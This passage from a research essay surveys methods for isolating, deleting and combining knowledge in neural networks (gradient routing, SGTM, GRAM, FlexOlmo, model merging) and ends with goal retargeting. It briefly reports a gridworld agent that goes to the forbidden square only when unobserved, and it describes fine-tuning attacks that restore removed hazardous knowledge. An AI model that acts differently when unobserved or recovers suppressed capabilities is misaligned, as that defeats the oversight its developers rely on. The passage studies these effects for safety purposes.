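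AI researcher Richard Ngo had earlier suggested something similar for unwanted traits such as deception or aggression. If researchers could find the module responsible for a trait, they could set its weights to zero, which he called *module pruning*, and then retrain the network to repair the damage. He also suggested, as a highly speculative idea, that developers could deliberately train an AI system to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour formed its own module, and then delete that module. However, the misbehaviour might not form a single module, because ordinary training rarely produces modules that are so cleanly separated.

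### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, avoided this problem by choosing the place themselves. A network learns from each example in two passes. In the forward pass it makes a prediction. In the backward pass the computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The resulting numbers, called the *gradient*, determine how training adjusts the weights. Gradient routing blocks or weakens parts of the gradient according to the example's label, and leaves the forward pass alone. To remove a subject from a language model, the researchers took four steps:

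1. They labelled examples of the subject.
2. They chose the weights that would hold it, usually by adding new neurons to the network.
3. They trained the network on all the data. The labelled examples mainly updated the chosen weights, and the other examples updated the network as usual.
4. They deleted the chosen weights and trained briefly on other data to repair any damage.

They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights that learned from children's stories. They aimed to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up about a fifth of the total. They measured the result by the model's *loss*, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. For comparison, they trained another model after filtering the labelled forest stories out of its data.

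When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the hardest method to reverse. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, and more of the removal lasted after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also raised the loss on all the other stories, and the increase grew as the researchers routed more data.

A model trained on every forest story can end up knowing less about forests than one trained on only a few. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to *absorption*. Training on the labelled stories creates units in the chosen region that help to predict anything about forests. Those units are also active when the network reads an unlabelled forest story, so they reduce the error on that story too, leaving little error to train the rest of the network to do the same.

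The explanation only holds if the chosen region helps predict unlabelled stories. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design in which each story passed through either a forest expert or a general expert, never both. The unlabelled forest stories all went to the general expert, which learned from them. Unless every forest story was labelled, deleting the forest expert improved the model's predictions of forest stories.

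In a larger test, a model with 700 million weights learned from educational web pages. The researchers routed only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccines", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss on both general text and hazardous biology, and slightly more on general text. But 32 steps of ordinary training reversed most of the increase on general text. Even after the researchers retrained the model on two hazardous texts, its loss on hazardous biology was 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 for general text. The 0.18 gap hardly changed when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the neurons had absorbed more of the subject than those words.

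### Confining a behaviour

Cloud and colleagues also tried to confine a behaviour, using reinforcement learning. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with two special squares, Diamond and Ghost. They wanted it to go to Diamond and avoid Ghost, but in some episodes the training program could not check which one it had reached. The agent's input showed which special squares were under observation.

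An ordinary agent received a reward of −1 for reaching Ghost under observation and +1 for reaching either square otherwise. It learned to avoid Ghost when observed and to go to a nearby Ghost when unobserved.

For gradient routing, the researchers built a network with one expert for each square and a gate that set how much each expert contributed. Observed episodes that ended at Diamond updated only the Diamond expert and the gate, which learned to give that expert more weight. Observed Ghost episodes trained the Ghost expert in the same way, while unobserved episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used the Diamond expert alone. With 5 per cent of episodes observed, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as many, and it had some success even at 1 per cent.

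This is close to what Ngo had in mind, because the agent learned both behaviours and the researchers then removed one. But each expert received the whole grid and produced its own moves, so the Ghost expert combined a destination with the skill of getting there and wasn't a goal module. If someone added walls, each expert would have to learn the detours separately. The method also needs episodes that people can sort by outcome, so it probably does little to isolate constant preferences, like EMO's document rule. Cloud and colleagues add that what remains after a deletion has to behave coherently by itself, which won't generally be true outside such a simple setting.

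### Missing and mistaken labels

Inaccurate labels are a serious problem when trying to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 per cent of the hazardous text, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Filtering with it would discard more than 8 per cent of the training data.

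Their own method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), is a stricter form of gradient routing. Cloud and colleagues had blocked the gradient at certain neurons on its way back through the network, which also changed the gradient for weights further back. SGTM computes the full gradient first and then sets some of it to zero. If g is the gradient for a weight w, the basic update is

new w = w − η × m × g

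where η is the size of the step and m is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. To remove biology, for example, SGTM reserves a few neurons and one attention head in each layer. (Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one word to another.) It then treats the training examples as follows:

| Example | Reserved weights during prediction | Reserved weights updated? | Other weights updated? |
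|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | on | yes | no |
| Labelled as something else | off | no | yes |
| Unlabelled | on | yes | yes |

Switching the reserved weights off for some examples teaches the rest of the model to work without them.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and tested the effect of missing labels. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million words and word fragments. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish words and fragments. They call the ratio of the second amount to the first *leakage*, and here it was about 0.7 per cent. It stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. With filtering, leakage is 100 per cent by definition, because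 the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

They also looked for direct evidence of absorption. Without any masking, they measured how strongly each test story would have changed each group of weights. Spanish stories would mostly have changed the Spanish weights, as the explanation predicts. English stories would have changed the general weights more than Spanish stories would, but by a much smaller margin, so the size of the updates may not fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

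In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, using the site's own topic classifier to label biology articles. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did, and its performance on the neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filtered models. SGTM also slowed general learning by about 5 per cent.

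The researchers then fine-tuned each model on biology until it matched an unfiltered one. This took 350 steps each for SGTM and the strict filter, 325 for the weak filter, and only 50 for RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which tries to remove a subject from a finished model by scrambling its activations on that subject. SGTM's slightly weaker general performance may explain part of its resistance to relearning. Late in fine-tuning, it recovered like a weakly filtered model whose training the researchers had stopped early to match SGTM's general performance.

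### GRAM

Earlier methods let a developer offer a model with or without one hazardous subject. Roland and colleagues wanted to offer many combinations from a single training run, so that a vaccine laboratory, for example, could use a model with virology but without cybersecurity. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives every layer of the network a small group of additional neurons for each restricted subject.

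When the model trains on a virology paper, the general neurons and the virology neurons predict the text together. The virology neurons always learn from it, but the general weights learn from only a fraction of such papers (half in the main experiment). A higher fraction makes the model better at virology but makes the knowledge harder to remove. When the model trains on general text, the general weights always learn, and sometimes a randomly chosen module is switched on too. This trains the general weights to work with and without the modules.

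Roland and colleagues report results as a *compute ratio*, because late in training even a small drop in loss takes a great deal of computation. Let L(s) be the loss of an ordinary model on some subject after s training steps. For another model M,

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of M) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

where L⁻¹ turns a loss back into the step at which the ordinary model reached it. If the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and had already matched M's loss by step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. This doesn't mean that M has 60 per cent of the knowledge, because much of what a model learns comes early in training.

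In the first test, a model with 26 million weights learned from two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. The researchers compared GRAM with four alternatives:

- *Filtering* trains a separate model for each combination of topics.
- *LoRA* trains a general model without the four topics, then adds an adapter for each.
- *Full fine-tuning* starts from a general model too, but makes a complete retrained copy for each topic.
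- *MaxEnt* is a form of post-hoc unlearning, which means that it alters a finished model. It trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible words when it reads the unwanted text.

The last column of the table gives the ratio after the researchers tried to restore each removed topic by fine-tuning on 128 stories.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
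|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is close to filtering in every column. A model trained on no stories about aliens can still predict most of the words in one because it was trained on so many other stories, which is why the ratio for a removed topic can be as high as 0.77, and filtering has the same limit. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal. LoRA removed more than GRAM, but its general performance was clearly worse.

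### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, and each module had 49 million. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general data contained 16 billion words and word fragments, and the data for each restricted subject contained about 40 million.

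GRAM and LoRA both nearly matched filtering's results on general text and on the kept and removed subjects, using a fifth of the computation needed to train the five filtered models. Their removal of knowledge also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million words and word fragments from each removed subject, while MaxEnt's mostly failed. So when every text has a correct label, this experiment gives little reason to prefer GRAM to a filtered model with adapters. Roland and colleagues point out that the small amount of specialist text favoured LoRA, which may lack the capacity to learn much larger subjects.

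The two methods differed when the researchers hid half the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, so they trained the general weights on hazardous papers, and the removed subjects kept a compute ratio of 0.85. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and trained the whole network on it. Its ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, presumably because of absorption. The labels in this test were missing at random, but real classifiers probably miss unusual cases most often, and a module trained on typical virology papers might not absorb those as well.

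GRAM also did better than LoRA when several modules were active together. With all four on, it performed the same on virology as with the virology module alone, although training had never switched on all four for labelled text. LoRA got worse on every subject when the researchers added all four adapters. Four modules that combine freely give 16 possible versions of the model, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. The test measured how well the model predicted each subject, not whether the combined versions are safe. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

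### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, this time keeping only virology. In larger models, the compute ratio for the removed subjects was lower, and fine-tuning restored less. They suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger ones also learn specialist facts that general text doesn't contain.

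The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed subjects, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge in a post about the paper. A developer who needs a model's knowledge of virology to stay below some fixed level therefore can't rely on the falling ratio. The fine-tuning attack used the same amount of text at every size, so it shrank relative to the training data as the models grew. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's score on virology, the subject it kept, jumped above the trend. The researchers attribute this to their settings and plotted a guess at the correct value, but they had only one run at that size.

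The GRAM experiments measured only how well models predict text, not whether a model can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Nobody has worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model (train it to follow requests) without weakening the separation. According to the same post, the research is preliminary and Anthropic hasn't applied it to its production models.

### One article among six million

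It is practical to set aside a separate group of neurons for each of four subjects, but not for each of millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a method, developed at about the same time as GRAM, for removing a single source, such as an article whose publisher withdraws permission. The largest of the paper's models, called NULLs, had a billion weights and learned from about six million Wikipedia articles.

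Each layer had 500 neurons that were always active and a pool of 8,000 others, which the researchers call sinks. A random-number generator used each article's title to pick 100 sinks for it, and only those sinks were active while the model read that article. Two articles share an average of 1.25 sinks (100 × 100 / 8,000), so most of an article's sinks are inactive while the model reads another.

Unlike GRAM, this method never blocks the gradient to the shared neurons. If a fact appears in only one article, the shared neurons begin to learn it too, but training on every other article also changes them. The article's sinks face much less interference, so they learn the fact sooner, and training then does little to keep it in the shared neurons. Facts that recur in many articles stay in the shared neurons.

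To test this, the researchers replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article. The model lost most facts that had appeared only in the original article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere. It closely matched a model trained without the article. In another test, they removed the seven Harry Potter books as a single source. Fine-tuning on part of the books restored the knowledge no faster than it taught a model never trained on them. The same fine-tuning reversed a post-hoc unlearning method within 10 steps.

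The developers have to define the sources before training, and the method can't yet handle requests that don't match one of them. Permanent deletion is also harder than switching sinks off. With six million articles, each sink belongs to about 75,000 of them. Setting one article's 100 sinks to zero would do little harm to the others, but doing this for 80 articles would erase about 63 per cent of the pool. In practice, an operator would have to keep the sinks and control which ones the model uses. That offers no protection once someone else has a copy of the weights.

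### Moving knowledge after pretraining

All these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to add a removable module to existing models. Their method, REX, works on mixtures of experts. Unlike EMO, which let experts specialise without labels, REX uses a labelled collection of hazardous texts.

In each layer, REX finds the eight experts that the router selects much more often for hazardous text than for ordinary text. It adds copies of them as new experts and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and ordinary text bypasses them. Additional penalties train the router to send only hazardous text to the new experts. The researchers then delete the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

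Three models were tested on a multiple-choice exam in hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The fine-tuning in the table used general instructions with the life-science material removed.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
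| The cleaned-up model after fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Ordinary RMU after fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

Deleting the new experts left much of the knowledge in place, so the low scores were due in large part to the clean-up. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning the cleaned-up model brought the score back almost exactly to its level before the clean-up. The fine-tuning apparently undid the clean-up, leaving only the effect of deleting the experts. That effect was specific to the new experts, because deleting the same number of other experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score.

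Fine-tuning worked better with the new experts attached. The router kept sending related text to them, and deleting them afterwards removed much of what the model had learned from that text. This is some evidence that a separation can partly survive instruction tuning. But it helps only the developer, who still has the experts. Someone who downloads the public version has to fine-tune it without them, so the fourth row of the table better indicates what they could recover. A deliberate attempt with biology texts would probably recover more.

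### Knowledge with harmless and harmful uses

Even a perfect virology module would contain the knowledge needed for both vaccines and weapons. GRAM can switch the module on only for vetted laboratories, but it can't control how they use that knowledge, and everyone else loses the vaccine knowledge along with the weapons knowledge.

The harm to neighbouring subjects can be considerable. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of a general exam but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall in its score. Intern-S2 scored 68.2 per cent on those subjects after REX, compared with 85.8 per cent after the clean-up alone. On all other subjects the difference was one point.

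A developer could confine a narrower subject to the module to protect ordinary biology, but a capable model might infer the missing parts from its remaining knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues found a harmless example of this. Some facts appeared in only one Wikipedia article, yet a model trained without that article could still predict them from related material. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing an ability may unavoidably damage others that depend on the same knowledge, and claim only that gradient routing may achieve a better compromise than filtering.

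A user can also supply the missing knowledge by pasting a textbook chapter into the prompt. Other researchers have shown that this works against models trained on filtered data, and Shilov and colleagues expect it to work against SGTM. Deleting the virology module removes what the model learned about viruses, but the model can still read about them and reason from what it reads.

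## Can separately trained modules be combined or moved between models?

In December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether AI systems from different teams would be able to share what they had learned. Hanson expected many systems to trade knowledge and skills, while Yudkowsky expected each system to do its own learning. The question mattered to them because many systems and their owners would advance together if improvements spread easily, but one system could get far ahead of everyone else if each improvement stayed in the system that made it.

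### The 2008 dispute

Yudkowsky started from how people built AI at the time. The author of a chess program could get a database of old games, but not the concepts another program had learned from them. It was easier to redo the learning from the raw examples, and he thought cheaper computing would make that easier still.

Yudkowsky explained this with two AI systems that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", even if both systems run the same source code. They could start a common language by looking at one apple together and matching the concepts it activates. Systems with different designs would find this much harder. However, he allowed that closely related systems might trade if someone designed them to, and that translation would probably not delay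 superintelligent systems for long.

Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that any young technology looks like this. Inventors try a wide variety of designs, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. Then people find out what works, and they settle on a few standards because it helps to use what everyone else uses. Companies selling software have a reason to make their systems compatible, while researchers who want to publish papers have little. Hanson also thought it was a fantasy that the right design could reach human-level intelligence from raw data alone. A capable system would need a lot of accumulated content, so groups that shared content would usually beat someone who started from scratch alone. By content he meant both facts and anything else that helps a system direct its attention to the right things.

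If Yudkowsky was right, we would expect developers to train each new system from raw data and import little from other people's systems, whereas Hanson's view implies that they would settle on a few designs and build on a shared stock of learned material.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, scored the debate's predictions and judged Hanson right on this one. ("Foom" was the debaters' word for a sudden, rapid increase in one system's intelligence.) According to the post, trading content had turned out to be "not particularly hard", partly because people can average the weights of two differently fine-tuned image generators and get a sensible mixture. Several commenters would have scored this prediction in Yudkowsky's favor.

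### Adding and subtracting weights

*Task arithmetic* treats what a model learned in fine-tuning as something people can add to another model. They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and the difference is called a *task vector*. If θ₀ stands for the original weights, and θ_A and θ_B for the weights after fine-tuning on tasks A and B, the combined model is

θ_combined = θ₀ + (θ_A − θ₀) + (θ_B − θ₀)

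Suppose a network has only two weights, which start at (1, 1). Training on task A changes them to (3, 1), so A's task vector is (2, 0). Training on task B changes them to (1, 4), so B's task vector is (0, 3). Adding both vectors to the original gives (3, 4), which keeps both changes.

Suppose training on B had given (−1, 4) instead. B's task vector would be (−2, 3), and the combined model would be (1, 4). The two changes to the first weight cancel, so the combined model loses everything learned from A and part of what was learned from B.

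*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys methods for combining weights and describes the same general pattern. Abilities survive merging when training on different tasks changed different weights, and degrade when the changes overlap and point in opposite directions. Researchers have several ways to reduce this degradation.

One is to weight each model's opinion by how much it depends on the weight in question. Fisher-weighted averaging estimates how strongly a small change to each weight would affect a model's predictions, and calls that number F. The combined value of a weight is then

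θ = (F_A × θ_A + F_B × θ_B) / (F_A + F_B)

In the example, the best value for the first weight is 3 for A and −1 for B. If F is 9 for A and 1 for B, the weighted average is (27 − 1)/10 = 2.6. This is close to A's best value, and the change from −1 has little effect on B.

TIES, another common method, first discards the smallest changes. For each remaining weight, it picks the direction, up or down, with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. If A raised a weight by 2 and B lowered it by 1, TIES keeps A's change and drops B's. DARE deletes a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate, so fewer weights are changed by more than one model. Localize-and-Stitch looks for the roughly 1 per cent of weights that matter most to each task and copies only those into the original model.

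All of these work by finding conflicts that one of the tasks can afford to lose. If both tasks really need the same weight to have different values, no single number will satisfy them. Song and Zheng say that nobody yet knows when such conflicts become impossible to resolve. (Merging can also undo a model's safety training, which is a matter for the safety of combined systems.)

### FlexOlmo

A system can avoid the conflict by storing both sets of weights and choosing between them as it runs. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *FLEXOLMO* for organisations, such as hospitals or newspapers, that might want to contribute to a shared language model without handing over their data.

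The researchers first train a model with 7 billion weights on public text. Each data owner then turns a copy of it into a small mixture of experts, with two experts per layer. One is the public model's own. The other starts as a duplicate of it and trains on the owner's data while the rest of the network stays frozen, so it learns to work with the public expert. Because every owner uses the same frozen public expert, the new experts should also work with each other, even though they were trained separately. The owners send in their experts without sharing their data.

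That leaves the router, which developers normally train on everyone's data at once. In FlexOlmo each owner supplies one row of it. When the model processes a word, represented by a list of numbers x, expert i gets the score

score_i = r_i · x + b_i

Here r_i is the owner's row. It starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, and the owner then trains it together with the expert. The model runs the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs M_i(x), with a larger share for higher scores:

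y = sum over the top k experts of share_i × M_i(x)

A chemistry expert and a law expert have each learned when to take over from the public expert, but nobody has compared them with each other, so one may simply give higher scores than the other. Setting b_i below zero for every private expert handicaps them, so each has to beat the public expert by a margin. Owners can also pick out public documents that resemble their private ones, which the developers can use to tune the finished router.

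The researchers tested this with the public expert and three others, for mathematics, code and educational text. They compared it with other ways of combining models, and with an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together:

| Model | Average over 24 tasks | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Model trained further on mathematics | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| Plain average of the models' weights | 39.6 | 17.5 |
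| Weighted average of the models' predictions | 43.4 | 21.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Joint training, same amount of computation | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Joint training, same amount of data | 51.5 | 53.4 |

FlexOlmo kept all of the gain in mathematics, while averaging lost most of it. FlexOlmo also beat joint training with the same amount of computation, but joint training did better when it could use all the data, which took twice the computation. Keeping the data owners separate therefore reduced performance, though by a fairly small amount.

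FlexOlmo's experts needed to train alongside the frozen public expert to combine well. Without the final tuning of the router, FlexOlmo averaged 46.7. When the experts also trained without the public expert, the average fell to 38.8, worse than averaging the weights. GRAM's modules also combined well, but they had trained inside one network, while FlexOlmo's shared only the public expert.

A larger version with eight experts averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best rival method. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 41 per cent over the public model, but 52.4 is only 24 per cent higher than 42.4. Some of the gain may come from size, because the larger version uses 20 billion weights for each word and the public model uses 7 billion.

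An owner who wants to withdraw their data asks the developers to delete the expert trained on it and that expert's row of the router. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. No other weights were trained on the owner's data, so deletion removes the data's influence completely, a stronger guarantee than most methods of removing knowledge offer. The optional tuning weakens this guarantee slightly, because a classifier that has seen the private documents chooses the similar public ones used for tuning. Deletion also leaves anything the model learned about the same subject from other data. If two newspapers reported the same election, deleting one paper's expert doesn't remove what the model learned from the other.

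Sharing an expert also reveals a little of its training data. The researchers gave models the opening of 10,000 mathematics documents and ten attempts to continue each one. The separate mathematics model reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents almost exactly, and FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert reproduced 0.7 per cent. A model that had never seen the documents reproduced 0.1 per cent, presumably because some continuations are obvious. For sensitive data, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues recommend adding enough randomness during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one record. Their "private" collections were stand-ins, such as news articles and Reddit posts, so the method is still unproven with real data owners.

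### WeAct

FlexOlmo's router picks experts for every word at every layer. In *WeAct*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched modules much less often and left the choice to an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. They trained three LoRA adapters for the same frozen model with 32 billion weights: one for planning, one for finding and checking evidence, and one for writing the answer.

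The agent loads an adapter by calling a tool, just as it does to run a web search. It uses that adapter's weights until it calls another tool to release them, and only one adapter is active at a time. The record of the work so far stays in place as text, so people can read the results that the planning adapter passes to the search adapter. During training, each adapter received the earlier stages of a task as input but learned to produce only its own stage and the call that hands control back.

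The researchers tested two versions. In WeAct-soft the agent decides which adapter to load, while in WeAct-hard the surrounding program makes it plan, search and write in that order. The table gives the average accuracy on eight sets of research questions.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| WeAct-hard | 45.5 |
| WeAct-soft | 43.2 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 42.8 |
| One large adapter for everything | 38.7 |
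| Best of three ways to merge the adapters | 35.7 |
| Original model with a standard agent prompt | 33.1 |

Each average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so WeAct-soft was not measurably better than ordinary fine-tuning. The version that gave the agent no choice of adapters had the best average. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping adapters separate but only weak evidence for letting an agent choose them, although WeAct-soft scored highest on two of the eight sets.

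Merging the same three adapters wasted most of what they had learned. To find out why, the researchers tested each merged version on examples from every stage and compared it with the adapter trained for that stage. The merged versions were worse at predicting the correct text in all three stages, even when the merge was a plain sum of the adapters, which discards nothing. At the writing stage, the sum also adds the planning and search adapters' changes to the same activations, and these interfere with the writing adapter's changes.

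A single adapter trained on the three stages one after another had a similar problem. It lost about half of its gains in writing, even though it had as many weights as the three separate adapters combined. With separate adapters, developers can replace the writing adapter or add one for code without changing the others. But switching between adapters takes time, because the model has to reread the conversation with the new weights.

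The researchers had trouble deciding where one adapter should end and the next begin. When they tried to separate finding evidence from checking it, small changes to their labelling rules moved the same piece of work from one category to the other. They settled on three stages partly because finer divisions were unstable.

### Why the starting network matters

FlexOlmo's experts and WeAct's adapters each fit one particular frozen model. Task arithmetic also assumes that the models it combines started from the same weights. The main reason for these limits is that the neurons in a layer have no natural order.

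Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first neuron copies x₁, its second copies x₂, and its output is 3 times the first neuron plus 5 times the second. Another network has the neurons the other way round, so its first neuron copies x₂, its second copies x₁, and its output is 5 times the first plus 3 times the second. The two networks give the same answer to every input:

| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | First network | Second network | Average of their weights |
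|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| (2, 1) | 11 | 11 | 12 |

Averaging their weights gives a network in which both neurons respond equally to both inputs, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) produce the same output. Copying a neuron that computes x₁ into the second network's first slot would also fail, because that slot is supposed to hold x₂.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's behaviour. If W₁ holds the weights going into the layer, W₂ holds the weights coming out, and P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, this means replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a layer of a language model has thousands of neurons. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost never end up with the same order, even if they have the same design and learn from the same data.

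Fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem, because it makes small changes to neurons that already have their roles. If neuron 12 helped to recognise place names before, it probably still does in every fine-tuned copy. Song and Zheng give a limit on how badly an average of two trained models can turn out:

loss of the average ≤ average of the two losses + (S/8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and S measures how sharply the loss can curve. Halving d cuts the possible extra loss to a quarter, so it helps a lot that fine-tuned copies of one model stay close together. Larger models also seem to merge more easily, though nobody has fully explained why.

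Researchers can sometimes repair a mismatch between two networks by finding which neurons do the same job in each, then reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging. This works only if the networks have the same shape and solved the task in roughly the same way. Even then, the matched neurons may be active at different strengths, in which case the average needs a further correction.

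*Subliminal Learning* (2025) suggests that whether a trait passes from one model to another depends heavily on their starting weights. The researchers took models with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had them write only lists of numbers. They filtered the lists to remove any reference to the trait and fine-tuned another model on them. The second model became fond of owls too if it had the same base as the first, but generally not if it had a different one. A likely explanation is that the numbers contain faint traces of how the first model's weights had changed, and that only a model with nearly the same weights responds to those traces in the same way. This makes it harder to separate knowledge from goals, because material that looks purely factual can pass on a preference between related models.

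### Translating between different models

Yudkowsky's two systems could start building a common language by looking at the same apple. Similarly, researchers can give two unrelated language models the same texts, record their activations, and train a map that turns one model's activations into the other's. In the example above, the map would swap the two neurons.

Such a map can translate a *steering direction*, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, such as towards refusing harmful requests. If adding (1, 0) has the desired effect in the first network, the map gives (0, 1) for the second. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this worked for refusing harmful requests and for switching off planted misbehaviour, in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Developers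 also use learned connections to join image models to language models. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cited such efforts while arguing that language models could also exchange knowledge with each other.

Moving an adapter this way is harder. A steering direction only has to be translated into the second model's activation space, whereas an adapter reads the model's activations and writes back to them, usually in many layers. Both its inputs and its outputs would need translating at each of those layers, and small errors would add up. The two models may also have different numbers of layers. Song and Zheng list combining weights from models with different designs as an unsolved problem.

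Steering also can't give a model new knowledge, because adding a direction only makes the model do more or less of something it can already represent. If the first model knows virology and the second doesn't, translating the first model's "virology" direction won't teach the second any virology.

### Who was right in 2008?

These results suggest that a change in weights usually transfers only to models with the same design and starting weights. Combining several changes also requires that they don't interfere with each other, or that something keeps them separate while the system runs. Modules work together much better if they were trained alongside a common partner. A trained map can transfer a direction between unrelated models, but there is little evidence yet that it can transfer a body of knowledge.

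Yudkowsky was mostly right about weights. Hanson correctly expected developers to converge on a few designs, and nearly all language models are now variants of one, the transformer. But their weights still aren't interchangeable, as Yudkowsky said of two systems with the same source code. One commenter on the 2023 post called the need for a common starting point "a pretty huge obstacle" that rules out sharing among most large language models. Another pointed out that developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away.

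Yudkowsky made an exception for closely related systems, but he seems to have underestimated how many there would be. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy and, in principle, transfer what it learns to any other copy. Such a family of models already has something like Hanson's common stock of content.

Systems can also share knowledge through text, which doesn't require common weights. In SkillsBench, skill files carried over between all the models. A commenter on the 2023 post described hobbyists who trained Llama models on text written by GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time. This partly fits both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions. The smaller models had to learn again from examples, as Yudkowsky expected, but the examples came from an AI system that had already done most of the learning. Yudkowsky thought it would take immense work to create a language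 in which different AI systems could tell each other facts. They learned to use human languages instead, and Hanson's view that AI would have to inherit much of what people had already written down looks right.

Another commenter suggested that language models rarely exchange knowledge because they all learn from much the same text, so each contains little that the others lack. If so, exchange should become more attractive when owners hold different private data, which is the case FlexOlmo was built for.

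The same limits apply to goals. A goal written as text can be given to almost any language model, but the new model will interpret it using its own concepts and pursue it alongside any tendencies it learned in training. A goal stored in weights or activations is harder to move, and researchers have to find it first.

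## Can a trained agent's goal be found and replaced?

Researchers can often redirect a trained agent by editing its activations or weights. But in the agents they have examined most closely, they haven't found an equivalent of the hospital robot's destination field, a single place that holds the goal and where any other goal could be substituted. John Wentworth based a proposal for aligning AI systems on the hope that such a place exists.

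### "Just Retarget the Search"

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, asked what people could do with excellent *interpretability* tools, meaning tools that show what the computations inside a network represent. He suggested using them to change the system's goal directly. This requires two assumptions, which *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a later post by another writer, spells out:

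- The system contains a general-purpose search, a procedure that takes a goal and returns a reasonable plan for achieving it. People can easily point this search at a different goal.
- The system has internal concepts that match the ones people use. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many kinds of mind, including human ones, will settle on roughly the same high-level concepts.

If both hold, the method has three steps:

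1. Find the internal concept that corresponds to what people want the system to aim for, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that this concept is its goal.

In the delivery robot's formula, a* = argmax over a of G(W(s, a)), these steps mean finding a concept in the world model W, finding the part that does the argmax, and using the concept as a new G.

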